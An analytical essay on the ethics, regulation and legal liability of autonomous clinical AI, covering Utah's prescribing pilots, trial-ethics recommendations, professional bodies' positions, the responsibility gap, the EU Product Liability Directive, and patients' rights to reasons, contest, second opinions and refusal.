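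A cancer treatment choice is different because which option is safest may depend on what the patient prefers. Many men with early prostate cancer can choose between surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. Their chances of survival over many years are similar with all three, but the risks of incontinence, impotence and anxiety differ. An AI that picked the treatment would have to decide how much each of these risks matters to a particular man. Here the arguments do justify requiring a human decision, and that decision is the patient's. They also strongly support having a clinician help him make it, since he may not know what he wants until he has talked it through. The AI can still estimate his risks, possibly better than the clinician can.

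These arguments all apply to withdrawing life support. The patient usually can't speak, so others have to work out what she would have wanted from an old document or half-remembered remarks. The decision is irreversible, and the second premise of the argument from safety is very hard to test here. If the AI predicts that a patient will not recover and doctors withdraw support, she dies and the prediction looks correct, whether or not she would have lived. The next version of the AI would then be trained on records of such deaths.

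*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* cites a suggestion by Meier and colleagues that machine intelligence could in time replace human ethical decisions in certain settings. Families and doctors disagree, get tired and make mistakes, and an AI might be more consistent. But consistency is worth little when nobody can check whether the answers are right, and relatives who believe the software got her wishes wrong need someone who can change the decision before it takes effect. In this case a human should therefore make the decision, and giving the family someone to contact afterwards is not enough.

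### Grading and licensing autonomy

The test cases support a graded approach, in which the system's freedom to act depends on the risk. Verdicchio and Perin discuss a five-level scheme by Bitterman and colleagues, adapted from self-driving cars, that ranges from presenting data to full automation. They doubt that a single scale of autonomy makes sense when so many people shape what a medical algorithm does. A single scale also leaves out whether a decision can be reversed and how much it depends on values, so prostate treatment and a retinal screen might be rated similarly if technical difficulty were the only measure.

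Another proposal, of which Utah's proposed "digital residency" is one version, is to license AI as states license practitioners. The comparison is appealing because doctors begin under close supervision, gain freedom as they show competence, work within a defined scope and can lose their licence. Testers can also put software through thousands of cases before it treats anyone, which would be impractical with a medical student.

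Licensing software differs from licensing a doctor in other ways. A licence assumes that a doctor changes little from one year to the next, but an update can alter software overnight. A fault in licensed software can also harm everyone who uses it on the same day, whereas a bad doctor harms her own patients. And doctors take care partly because they fear disgrace, which software does not. Verdicchio and Perin would treat AI as a danger to be contained by suspending, reprogramming or banning it, and would hold only humans to blame. A licence can serve this purpose if it covers one version of the software and one task, and if a named organisation is responsible for the software.

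Legislators can also use the comparison between AI and human clinicians to keep AI out of medicine. Zikry describes a New York bill that likens clinical AI to a person practising medicine without a licence, and says the bill could make even basic medical guidance from AI illegal. He favours a uniform federal standard that requires independent evidence of safety and tests by people who try to make the system fail.

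### Trials of the whole care pathway

Both grading and licensing depend on good trials. For *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues convened 14 American experts to apply seven established principles of research ethics, such as scientific validity and informed consent, to trials of autonomous AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Their example was a trial of autonomous retinal screening in young people with diabetes.

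Only ten experts answered the second survey, so agreement from eight (80 per cent) was enough for consensus. They reached consensus on nine statements, including that researchers should first compare the tool with the care an ophthalmologist would give. They disagreed about whether evaluating clinical AI differs significantly from evaluating any other treatment, and about screening people who may not get treatment. Some thought the money would do more good elsewhere, while others thought that patients benefit from knowing their diagnosis, and that nobody can see gaps in treatment without diagnosing people first.

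Published in August 2026, the paper ends with nine recommendations. Researchers should:

- compare the training data with the people in the trial
- decide beforehand what difference in performance between groups would lead them to modify, monitor or withhold the tool
- test it in the kinds of clinic that will use it
- identify existing barriers to care and plan how to reduce them
- record how patients, clinicians or communities shaped the trial
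- tell participants what the AI does and how others may use their data
- compare the tool with current practice
- check that patients can get follow-up care
- find out whether costs shift to patients or poorer clinics

One of the authors, Michael Abràmoff, is a director of Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal screening device LumineticsCore. His role is a reason for other groups to repeat the exercise, although several of the recommendations would make trials harder for a company like this.

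In her response, Sullivan argues that researchers should judge the complete care pathway and compare it with the pathway it replaces. Suppose, for example, that 200 people in a district have diabetic eye disease. Under the old pathway, 45 per cent of them see a specialist, who detects 90 per cent of the disease, so 81 people are diagnosed by someone who can treat them. With AI in the local clinic, 95 per cent are tested and the software detects 87 per cent of the disease, which gives 165 correct positive results. If only 40 per cent of those people then reach a specialist, 66 can get treatment. The new pathway detects about twice as many cases, but 15 fewer people can get treatment. It does better than the old one only if about half or more of the people with positive results reach a specialist.

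Sullivan also thinks the recommendations leave too much to investigators. She wants trial protocols to set thresholds and the action that follows from each. Nichol and colleagues already ask for this on differences between groups, but her other demands are new. She wants clinics to document before enrolment that they can handle the referrals, the budget to show who pays for further tests and treatment, and independent reviewers to be able to check that the trial kept to these terms. She also wants the protocol to specify who can override or suspend the system and which software changes require fresh validation.

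These proposals treat a clinician's approval as one part of a pathway that researchers can test against other safeguards. They suit screening best. Sullivan notes that the panel's advice may not apply unchanged to treatment decisions. Those decisions can also depend on a patient's values, and a pathway trial could not determine how much the man with prostate cancer should mind incontinence.

### Positions of the professional bodies

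The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets the strictest requirement. It defines "physician-in-the-loop" to mean that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect care. Applied literally, this would rule out autonomous retinal screening and the automatic adjustment of background insulin. Yet the preamble accepts that AI "may perform independently" in specific, well-defined tasks, under human accountability, and the statement does not reconcile the two positions. It also says that the explanation a system must offer should increase with the clinical risk and with the system's autonomy, a requirement that makes little sense unless some systems have autonomy. Patients, it adds, should be able to refuse AI where feasible.

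In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies requiring that AI tools that diagnose, prescribe or manage care be part of a physician-led team and work at the direction of the treating physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The AMA also opposes letting autonomous or semi-autonomous AI replace physician review when insurers decide what to cover, according to its *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*.

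The framework that the AMA released on October 13 leaves more room for autonomy. It covers AI agents that perform clinical functions, and its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", as Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Users are to ask what the AI does, what evidence shows that it can do this, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The framework is not binding, but it allows authority and oversight to change with the evidence, so a system could be given more autonomy. The June policy on physician direction seems to rule that out.

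The AMA also runs the coding system that American insurers use to pay for care, and the codes already have a category for autonomous AI. The National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes a proposal to let hospitals bill for analyses that algorithms produce without a physician at the point of care. Nursing organisations object that nurses still cannot bill separately for their own work. Professional bodies know a great deal about patient care but also have incomes to protect, so their support for human review, or for payments that don't require it, needs the same evidence as anyone else's.

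The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, says that humans should remain in full control of health care systems and medical decisions. It also describes points of human supervision before and after an algorithm runs, which leaves room for oversight without approval of each output. According to the World Health Professions Alliance's *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026), the World Medical Association and other professional bodies urged at the WHO's assembly in May 2026 that AI support, not replace, the relationship between patients and health professionals.

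## Responsibility and liability when no clinician decides

Suppose the woman in the lisinopril example gets her renewal after Utah has stopped requiring advance review, and no physician looks at her case. She keeps taking the tablets with her potassium supplement, her blood potassium rises, and her heart goes into a dangerous rhythm. She survives with lasting damage. Most people would want someone to be accountable, but "accountable" could mean four different things.

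When a system harms a patient, someone may deserve blame, and even resentment or punishment, for behaving badly. Someone may owe the patient an explanation, someone may owe her compensation, and someone may be able to correct the system before it harms the next patient. These may be different people. An insurer can pay without having done anything wrong, and the engineer who can fix the fault may have joined the company after the harm occurred. Verdicchio and Perin quote a similar list from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. The group concluded that nobody can shift moral responsibility, in any of its senses, to a machine.

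### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, when he was writing about machines that learn. Applied to clinical AI, the argument runs:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. When an autonomous, opaque system harms a patient, nobody controlled that output or could have known that the system would produce it.
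3. So nobody is to blame.

The second premise has some support. No physician saw the woman's case. The engineers set the software's goals, but Verdicchio and Perin explain that in machine learning the rules develop inside the model, and programmers can measure only whether its answers match the known ones. Perhaps no single person understands the whole product. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes "diffuse development", in which separate teams build the components in different places.

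Autonomy and opacity both matter to the argument for a responsibility gap, because people lack control over an autonomous system and knowledge of what an opaque one will do. If a clinic's system automatically cancels repeat prescriptions under a simple written rule, it is autonomous but creates no responsibility gap, because whoever wrote the rule knew what it would do.

The usual reply to the second premise is that people can be responsible because of control and knowledge they had earlier. A driver who falls asleep has no control when her car crosses the line, but we blame her for setting out exhausted. Similarly, people decided that the software could renew lisinopril without recent blood tests, chose its questions, and agreed to end advance review. They could not have foreseen this particular patient, but the interaction between lisinopril and potassium is well known, and they could have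 foreseen that some patients would take both.

Verdicchio and Perin argue that only humans are to blame, including the programmers and users who shaped how the system operates. On their account, responsible people need normal capacities, normal circumstances and an awareness that their decisions are their own, but they need not be free of all outside causes. Blame is partly meant to motivate people to follow rules, and blaming software cannot do that because software does not recognise an act as its own.

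This reply means that in some cases nobody is to blame. A company might test thousands of drug combinations, pay independent doctors to check the results, monitor the system carefully and still miss a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Similarly, nobody is to blame when a patient has a rare allergic reaction to a properly prescribed drug. Compensating the patient and fixing the fault matter more than assigning blame, and both can be done without it.

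Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse after the first report of a harmed patient, because the company may then learn of a risk it did not know about at launch. If its managers keep the software running unchanged, they are more to blame for the second injury than for the first.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that blame falls on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

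In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had not been watching the road, but Uber had given her a monotonous job that people predictably fail at.

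*AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* (Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues, 2024) matches types of error in AI-assisted care to the people who might be responsible for them. It attributes an incorrect AI recommendation to those who trained or programmed the system, perhaps together with the organisation that bought it. It attributes a failure to interpret the output properly, including passive acceptance of a wrong one, to the physician or her hospital. When a physician tired from reviewing AI outputs all day approves a bad recommendation, both kinds of error have occurred. She is easier to hold liable because her name is in the record, whereas proving a fault in the software takes experts and money.

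HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that, according to Nolla's chief executive, each acne prescription its software writes in Utah will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Suppose that, after advance review has ended, the software mistakes rosacea for acne and prescribes tretinoin, which badly inflames the patient's skin. If the named clinician never saw the case, she could explain the decision only by reading the software's log. If she also had no say in how the software works, she does not deserve blame, but a patient looking for someone to sue would find her name first.

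A physician bears more responsibility if she did more than lend her name. She is responsible for mistakes in the treatment protocol if she wrote it, or if she noticed the same confusion in last month's sample and did nothing. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical board will oversee the prescription reviews at Nolla. That physician could fairly be held more responsible than one whose name is only on the label, provided they can stop the software as well as comment on it.

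The licensing division promises not to discipline Doctronic's named prescribers. In the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits this promise to prescribers who do not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider. The aim is presumably to hold doctors who treat patients to the ordinary standards. But a named prescriber who calls a patient about her potassium, or takes a worried pharmacist's call, could lose this protection.

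Utah has agreed not to enforce some licensing standards, so a named prescriber who had no part in the decision is safe from discipline by the licensing division but can still be sued for damages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these practitioners are unchanged. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the agreement.

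### One harmful renewal, four possible defendants

American courts have not decided who pays in a case like the woman's. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford scholar Michelle Mello said it is unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked the courts yet. Drabiak names four grounds on which patients might sue over medical AI: malpractice, lack of informed consent, the institution's own negligence and product liability.

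A malpractice claim requires harm, a departure from the standard of care, and a causal link between them. Terranova and colleagues explain that courts usually set the standard by asking what a competent physician with similar training and resources would have done. That standard would help the woman, because a competent physician who heard about the supplement would have stopped the renewal or ordered a blood test. But a court would first have to decide whether to hold software to a physician's standard or to ask only whether the company acted reasonably in letting the software decide.

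The causal link could be harder to prove. If the woman argues that the company was negligent in not having a physician review her renewal, she must show that a review would probably have prevented the harm. If the evidence is that reviewers catch 40 per cent of such errors, a review would probably not have prevented it, and the claim fails. At 60 per cent, the claim could succeed. She does better to argue that the software should have acted on what she told it, because that claim does not depend on whether a physician would have caught the error.

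She could also sue Doctronic, as the developer, on the ground that the software was a defective product. In many states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. A fixed rule that sends every patient who takes both lisinopril and potassium to a physician would be an inexpensive alternative. But courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

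Doctronic could answer a product liability claim by arguing that it provides a medical service, and a malpractice claim by arguing that software is not a medical professional. If a court accepted both arguments, the woman could still sue for ordinary negligence, but she would have to prove that the company was careless.

Two of a company's common defences would be weaker when no clinician decides. Drug and device makers can generally meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who then decides. That rule makes little sense when there is no such doctor, so a court might require the company to warn the patient directly. The second defence is that federal approval blocks some state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval of a device blocks many such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims about a device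 cleared as equivalent to an older one, which is the route UpDoc took. Doctronic's software has neither approval nor clearance to rely on.

Doctronic is both the developer and the clinic, but a hospital that bought the software would be a separate defendant. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, but software is not an employee, so the patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring it. Drabiak's list of known causes of error includes upgrades, changed data fields and rules switched off by accident. If the hospital renamed the supplements field and the software then read it as empty, the hospital made the change, but the developer arguably should have made the software stop when the field went missing.

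The supervising physician's legal risk depends on what she did. If she reviewed the renewal and overlooked the potassium, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim against her. If she was only the named prescriber, the claim is much weaker, although she may still have to pay a lawyer to defend her.

The state is the least likely of the four to pay. In the agreement, Doctronic promises to hold the Office and the licensing division harmless for claims arising from its work, and Utah's Governmental Immunity Act generally protects the state from suits over the approvals it grants. Yet the state can change or cancel the pilot, which gives it more power than anyone else outside the company to correct the system. If officials use that power badly, voters and legislators can hold them to account, but the woman probably can't recover damages from them.

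### Insurance and the Utah agreements

Patients who sue a company that cannot pay will recover little. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol any patients. It also says their contracts forbid them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use. Neither requirement is in the agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025, which requires only that the company have the "financial resources" to use the technology responsibly. A later amendment may have added them. Doctronic told Marketplace that it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI.

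The amount of insurance cover matters more for software than for a single doctor, because one fault can injure many people before anyone notices it. If a missed drug interaction harmed 200 patients and each was owed $500,000, the bill would be $100 million. A young company that insures itself would have to pay this from its own funds, and could go bankrupt before it had paid everyone.

According to the National Law Review, Utah law allows these agreements to include restitution to users. The Office could therefore have required Doctronic to compensate any patient injured by a wrong prescription renewal that no physician had approved, without requiring proof of negligence. The October 2025 agreement has no such term.

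Patients may also have trouble getting evidence. Telehealth providers in Utah must normally keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's software from that duty. Once the woman has sued, her lawyer can demand the company's log of the software's decisions, but she may need the log earlier to find out whether she has a case.

Some developers accept liability voluntarily. The American Medical Association said in its 2019 policy on AI that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for a misdiagnosis and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. Digital Diagnostics has said it does this for its retinal screening device. The arrangement makes sense because the developer knows the most about the system, can fix it and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. Developers can fairly exclude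 errors that a clinic causes by using the device improperly, for example by skipping the eye drops or retakes, as long as the patient can then recover from the clinic.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines it as one. The definition covers software on a device or in the cloud, including AI. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took all reasonable care. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but the new directive's recitals treat software as newly placed on the market when an update substantially modifies it.

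A mistake does not prove that the software was defective. If skin software clears a mole that later turns out to be melanoma, the patient must still show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, because no test catches every cancer. She might do so if the company's data showed that the software missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin and the company had told nobody.

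To get that data, she has to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

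The directive also eases the patient's burden of proof when a system is opaque. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company can try to prove otherwise. The company therefore bears more of the risk that an injury caused by an opaque system cannot be explained.

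Some injuries will still go uncompensated. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although member states may restrict this defence. The directive mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A clinic that only used the software badly is not liable under the directive, so the patient would have to prove fault under national law.

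The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims easier to prove by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Claims against clinics and hospitals will continue to vary from country to country.

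The Product Liability Directive also depends on national legislation, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's 1989 product liability act. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Courts there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient might have a claim against the state for failing to act in time.

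## Procedural fairness: reasons, contest and refusal

Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision. It consists of notice, relevant reasons, and a chance to be heard and to appeal. Health services owe it to every patient, including those for whom the AI decided correctly, whereas liability law helps patients after a system has injured them.

Suppose software turns a woman down for a home-nursing programme, and the decision is right because other patients need the places more. If the clinic sends her a one-line refusal without reasons, she can't tell whether it was caused by a typing error in her record. She may spend months hoping for a place, or stop trusting the clinic about other things. Even if she does neither, she can fairly object that the clinic made a decision about her health and did not think she needed to know why.

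### Findings of fact and choices between patients

The philosopher John Rawls contrasted a criminal trial with a fair bet. The right verdict in a trial depends only on whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a scrupulous trial can convict an innocent person. Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases like the bet, where there is no right answer beforehand and the result is fair because the players kept to fair rules.

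A diagnosis resembles the trial because a mole either is a melanoma or isn't, and a considerate process doesn't make a wrong answer right. Choosing who gets a nursing place is closer to the bet, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about who should come first. The philosopher Norman Daniels drew on Rawls to argue that such choices are just when they result from a fair process (Badano, 2017, *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*). Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, add that decisions must also meet wider requirements of justice, such as not discriminating, so a fair process can't justify every result.

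A patient who hears only "no referral" can't tell whether the software found nothing wrong or found a problem but ranked other people as more urgent. The reason affects how she can contest the decision. She can challenge a diagnosis as false, and new evidence may settle the matter. If she contests her ranking, she may accept every fact behind it but object to the rule used, and somebody else may lose a place if she wins.

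### Four conditions for a fair ranking

Daniels and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed four conditions for a fair process of setting limits in health care, which they called accountability for reasonableness. Rid, a bioethicist, points out that Daniels's broader theory of justice gives little practical guidance when resources are especially scarce, and Daniels uses the four conditions to fill that gap. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, recalls that some countries first appointed national commissions to agree on principles for rationing, but critics found the principles too general and unclear to use. People who disagree about principles may still agree on a process.

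Heinrichs (2023) quotes the conditions in full in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, and *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* applies them to intensive care. A hypothetical health service can illustrate what the conditions would require of AI. It has 200 places on a home-nursing programme for heart failure and 1,000 patients who qualify. Software ranks the patients, and the top 200 get an offer without a clinician approving the list.

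Publicity requires the service to make its decisions and the reasons for them accessible. Daniels writes that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved". The service would have to publish what the software predicts, what data it uses, how it combines them and who chose the method. It would also tell each patient that software ranked her, what her rank was and which factors affected it most. Publishing the computer code would help auditors but few patients. If the seller won't let the service disclose what the score measures, the service can't meet this condition and should buy different software.

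Relevance requires the service to give a reasonable explanation of how it seeks value for money in meeting people's varied needs, based on evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant. Listing a model's inputs is not enough to explain this. Suppose the software lowers a patient's rank if she has missed appointments. The service might argue that nurses can't help someone who is never at home, but she may have missed the appointments because she had no transport to the hospital, which would be a reason to send a nurse. The service should justify each input in writing, and patients should help decide whether the justification is good enough.

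*Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found this condition only partly met in a programme to manage waiting times. The experts mostly used similar reasons, but they didn't state them explicitly or apply them consistently, and the public had no part in the decisions. One patient representative may not be enough. Daniels mentions two committees on new technologies. The cancer committee had three lay members, while the heart disease committee had only one, who was less effective.

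The revision and appeals condition covers both single decisions and the policy behind them. A patient must be able to correct her record, and the service must be able to change the method when new evidence appears. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly calls for regular reassessment of AI that influences who gets care, since resources and patient populations change. The service also needs places to give patients whose appeals succeed. If it fills all 200 at once and ten appeals later succeed, it must either take places from ten other patients or make the ten successful appellants wait. It could avoid this by offering 190 places and holding ten back until the appeals are decided.

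Regulation means someone enforces the other three conditions. Daniels and Sabin say this enforcement can be voluntary or public. For the nursing programme, an outside auditor could rerun a sample of rankings, check that patients received their reasons, and measure how long appeals take to be answered. The auditor would need the power to suspend the software, because a service that depends on it has little incentive to act on a critical report. Even full compliance would not guarantee fair results. Heinrichs objects that a fair procedure can hide unequal effects on different groups.

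### Whether relevance is enough

Alex Friedman thinks the relevance condition assumes too much agreement. Heinrichs summarises three of his objections. Reasonable people disagree about whether some reasons, such as a patient's age, should count at all. If they agree on which reasons count, they may still disagree just as deeply about how much weight to give each one. They also disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. For example, one person may think the sanctity of life must come into every decision, while another thinks nobody can be expected to accept it as a reason.

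Changing the weights can change which patient comes first. Suppose everyone accepts that the nursing programme should consider how ill patients are and how much nursing would help them, each scored out of ten. Patient A scores 9 for illness and 4 for benefit, and patient B scores 5 and 7. If illness counts for 40 per cent of the total, B comes first by 6.2 to 6.0. If it counts for 50 per cent, A comes first by 6.5 to 6.0. Both rankings use only relevant reasons, so the relevance condition gives no basis for choosing between them.

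Badano worries that decision-makers who have no explicit principle for weighing one value against another fall back on intuition, which they can't fully explain to others. Powerful interests can then influence the result without anyone noticing. He gives the example of Herceptin in Britain in 2005, when newspapers and campaigners pressed local health bodies to fund the drug for early breast cancer before regulators had licensed it for that use. One body reversed its refusal after the health secretary met its staff.

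Ranking software could make this kind of influence easier to detect, because a designer who combines two scores has to give each a numerical weight. Anyone can then check how the ranking changes when a weight rises from 40 to 50 per cent, which they can't do when a committee says it "took everything into account". The weights may still reflect a designer's intuition or a manufacturer's lobbying, and a machine learning model may have no single weight to publish. Friedman wants the public involved at every stage, with no type of reason ruled out beforehand. For the nursing programme, patients could help set the weights before anyone knows who would gain from them.

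Badano's other objection is about adding up benefits across people. Suppose a budget could give ten very ill patients an extra year of healthy life each, or 1,000 mildly ill patients an extra four days each. The first option produces 10 years in total and the second about 11, so a cost-effectiveness calculation favours the second. Badano thinks it is unfair to ask someone to give up a year for a group in which nobody would lose more than four days. The relevance condition can't rule out choosing the second option, because total benefit is relevant to value for money.

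Badano suggests replacing relevance with "full acceptability", under which decisions should rest on reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since somebody always loses, the service would compare patients in pairs and give priority to the person with the strongest individual claim. In the example, the ten very ill patients would come first. Badano acknowledges that some defenders of this method allow weaker claims to be added together if they are still strong enough to matter. Someone then has to decide whether four days is enough, or forty, so full acceptability reduces the role of intuition but doesn't remove it.

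### Information for contesting a diagnosis

Contestability is a patient's practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that a right to disagree is useless on its own, because a patient can't object effectively without information. They identify four aspects of an AI diagnosis that a patient should be able to contest, and 13 things the patient may need to know.

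| What she can contest | Interest at stake | What she can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Privacy, and safety from errors in her record | What types of data the system used and where they came from |
| Bias | Freedom from discrimination | What data trained the system, who labelled them and what tests for bias it went through |
| Performance | Safety from a wrong diagnosis | How well the system performs, how testers measured this, which inputs mattered most, what the alternatives are and what would reopen the decision |
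| Division of labour | Safety from badly organised care | What the AI did, what health professionals did and who is legally responsible |

Accuracy figures alone do little to help a patient contest a decision. If a system is right 95 times in 100, she still doesn't know whether her case is one of the other five. Telling her the inputs, the alternatives and the conditions for reopening the decision gives her something specific to dispute. For example, she might reply that the system used last year's blood test.

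Ploug and Holm don't expect clinics to give every patient all 13 items. They think most patients will be satisfied with a doctor's explanation, so the only thing clinics must tell every patient is that AI contributed. Developers and clinics must have the rest ready for anyone who asks, and clinics must train staff to explain it. But when an autonomous system closes a case, there may be no doctor to explain the result. The first notice must then also include at least the main grounds for the result, what would reopen the decision and how to reach a person.

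Ploug and Holm would also apply comparable requirements to doctors, who can be biased and can't fully reconstruct their own reasoning. They suggest that requirements may need to be stricter for courts and lenders, which weigh a person's interests against other people's, than for clinics, which must serve the patient. Diagnosis fits that description of clinics, but the nursing programme also weighs patients against each other. By Ploug and Holm's reasoning, software that allocates care should therefore meet stricter requirements than software that diagnoses.

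### A second opinion from another machine

Information lets a patient object to an AI's decision, but correcting an error usually takes another assessment. Ploug and Holm (2023) argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* that patients should have a right to a second opinion whenever AI helps to diagnose them or plan their treatment. They reason that people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm, and that AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions. Patients who refuse AI avoid its errors but lose its benefits, whereas a second opinion can correct an error without giving up those benefits.

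One argument for treating AI differently from doctors is that a fixed model gives the same output whenever it gets the same data. Asking it to reconsider is therefore pointless, while a doctor who looks again may notice something she missed. The argument fits a retinal screening device better than a chatbot, which may answer differently the second time. But the chatbot's new answer still comes from the same training, so it is not an independent opinion.

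Ploug and Holm think a separate AI system could give the second opinion, perhaps more cheaply than a physician. They leave open how different the two systems must be. Suppose each system misses 10 of every 100 melanomas. If their errors are unrelated, the second will catch nine of the ten that the first missed. If both were trained on similar photographs and tend to miss the same pale lesions, it might catch only two. Systems from different companies can still make the same errors, so a clinic should test the second system on cases that the first got wrong.

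Physicians have a similar problem if they see the AI's answer first or are out of practice at working without it. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients might choose between a physician and another AI, though they accept that cost and performance could eventually justify offering only the AI. They also defend a patient's right to *be offered* an AI diagnosis that nobody can explain as a physician would, if it is likely to give a better result than one involving a human. A rule that a human must always decide would deny patients that choice.

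### The right to refuse AI

Some patients will not want AI involved in their care at all. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Ploug and Holm (2020) defend these patients' right to withdraw on three grounds: physicians help patients form and act on their values, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and a patient may have rational concerns about AI's effects on society. On the third ground, a patient could refuse even a system she believes is accurate.

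The legal scholar Iñigo de Miguel Beriain agrees that patients should have the right, but doesn't think it should depend on whether their concerns are rational. That would require someone to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He bases the right on autonomy and social pluralism, with limits. A patient can't use it to make a physician cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment. It also doesn't apply if the cost is too high, or if honouring it would deprive other patients of adequate care.

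Whether refusals cost too much or harm other patients depends on how many people refuse. Suppose software screens 2,000 patients a year for eye disease, and the clinic's ophthalmologist has time for 100 extra examinations. She can examine all 60 patients who refuse the software if the refusal rate is 3 per cent, but at 15 per cent she can examine only 100 of the 300 unless she takes appointments from people whose results suggest disease. A clinic could reasonably honour refusals up to its capacity and offer a longer wait to anyone who refuses after that.

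Refusing AI is more complicated when it ranks patients, because a patient who refuses still has to be compared with the others. If a nurse scores her by hand and software scores everyone else, the difference in method may give her an unfair advantage or disadvantage. The service could have the nurse apply the same published rule as the software, but this wouldn't help a patient who objects to the rule itself rather than to being scored by a machine.

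According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, Ploug and others have since called for legal rights of this kind in a 2025 commentary. One is a right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without consent. It would protect someone from software that looked for signs of depression in her social media posts. She might never learn that the software had made a decision she could contest.

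### Explanations and good reasons for trust

Ploug and Holm ask for the main inputs behind a diagnosis, but not a complete account of how the model combined them. Ethicists disagree about whether that is enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the dispute and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

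Some follow London in putting accuracy above explainability, because less accurate tools lead to avoidable illness and death. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol and many antidepressants because trials show these drugs work, without fully knowing how. On this view, fairness to a patient requires good evidence that the system works for people like her and a real chance to challenge the result.

The other side follows Luciano Floridi, who proposed explainability as a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Its supporters reply that the results of drug trials carry over to new hospitals more reliably than the results of AI tests. They cite a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy that outperformed expert ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit Thai hospital. They add that a doctor who prescribes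 lithium knows why she chose it for the patient, even if she doesn't know how it acts on the brain.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data without understanding the model. The lighting problem in Thailand also seems to support better testing more than explanation, since knowing how the model worked would not have improved the lighting. But their defence depends on a clinician being there to make the comparison, and they find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling.

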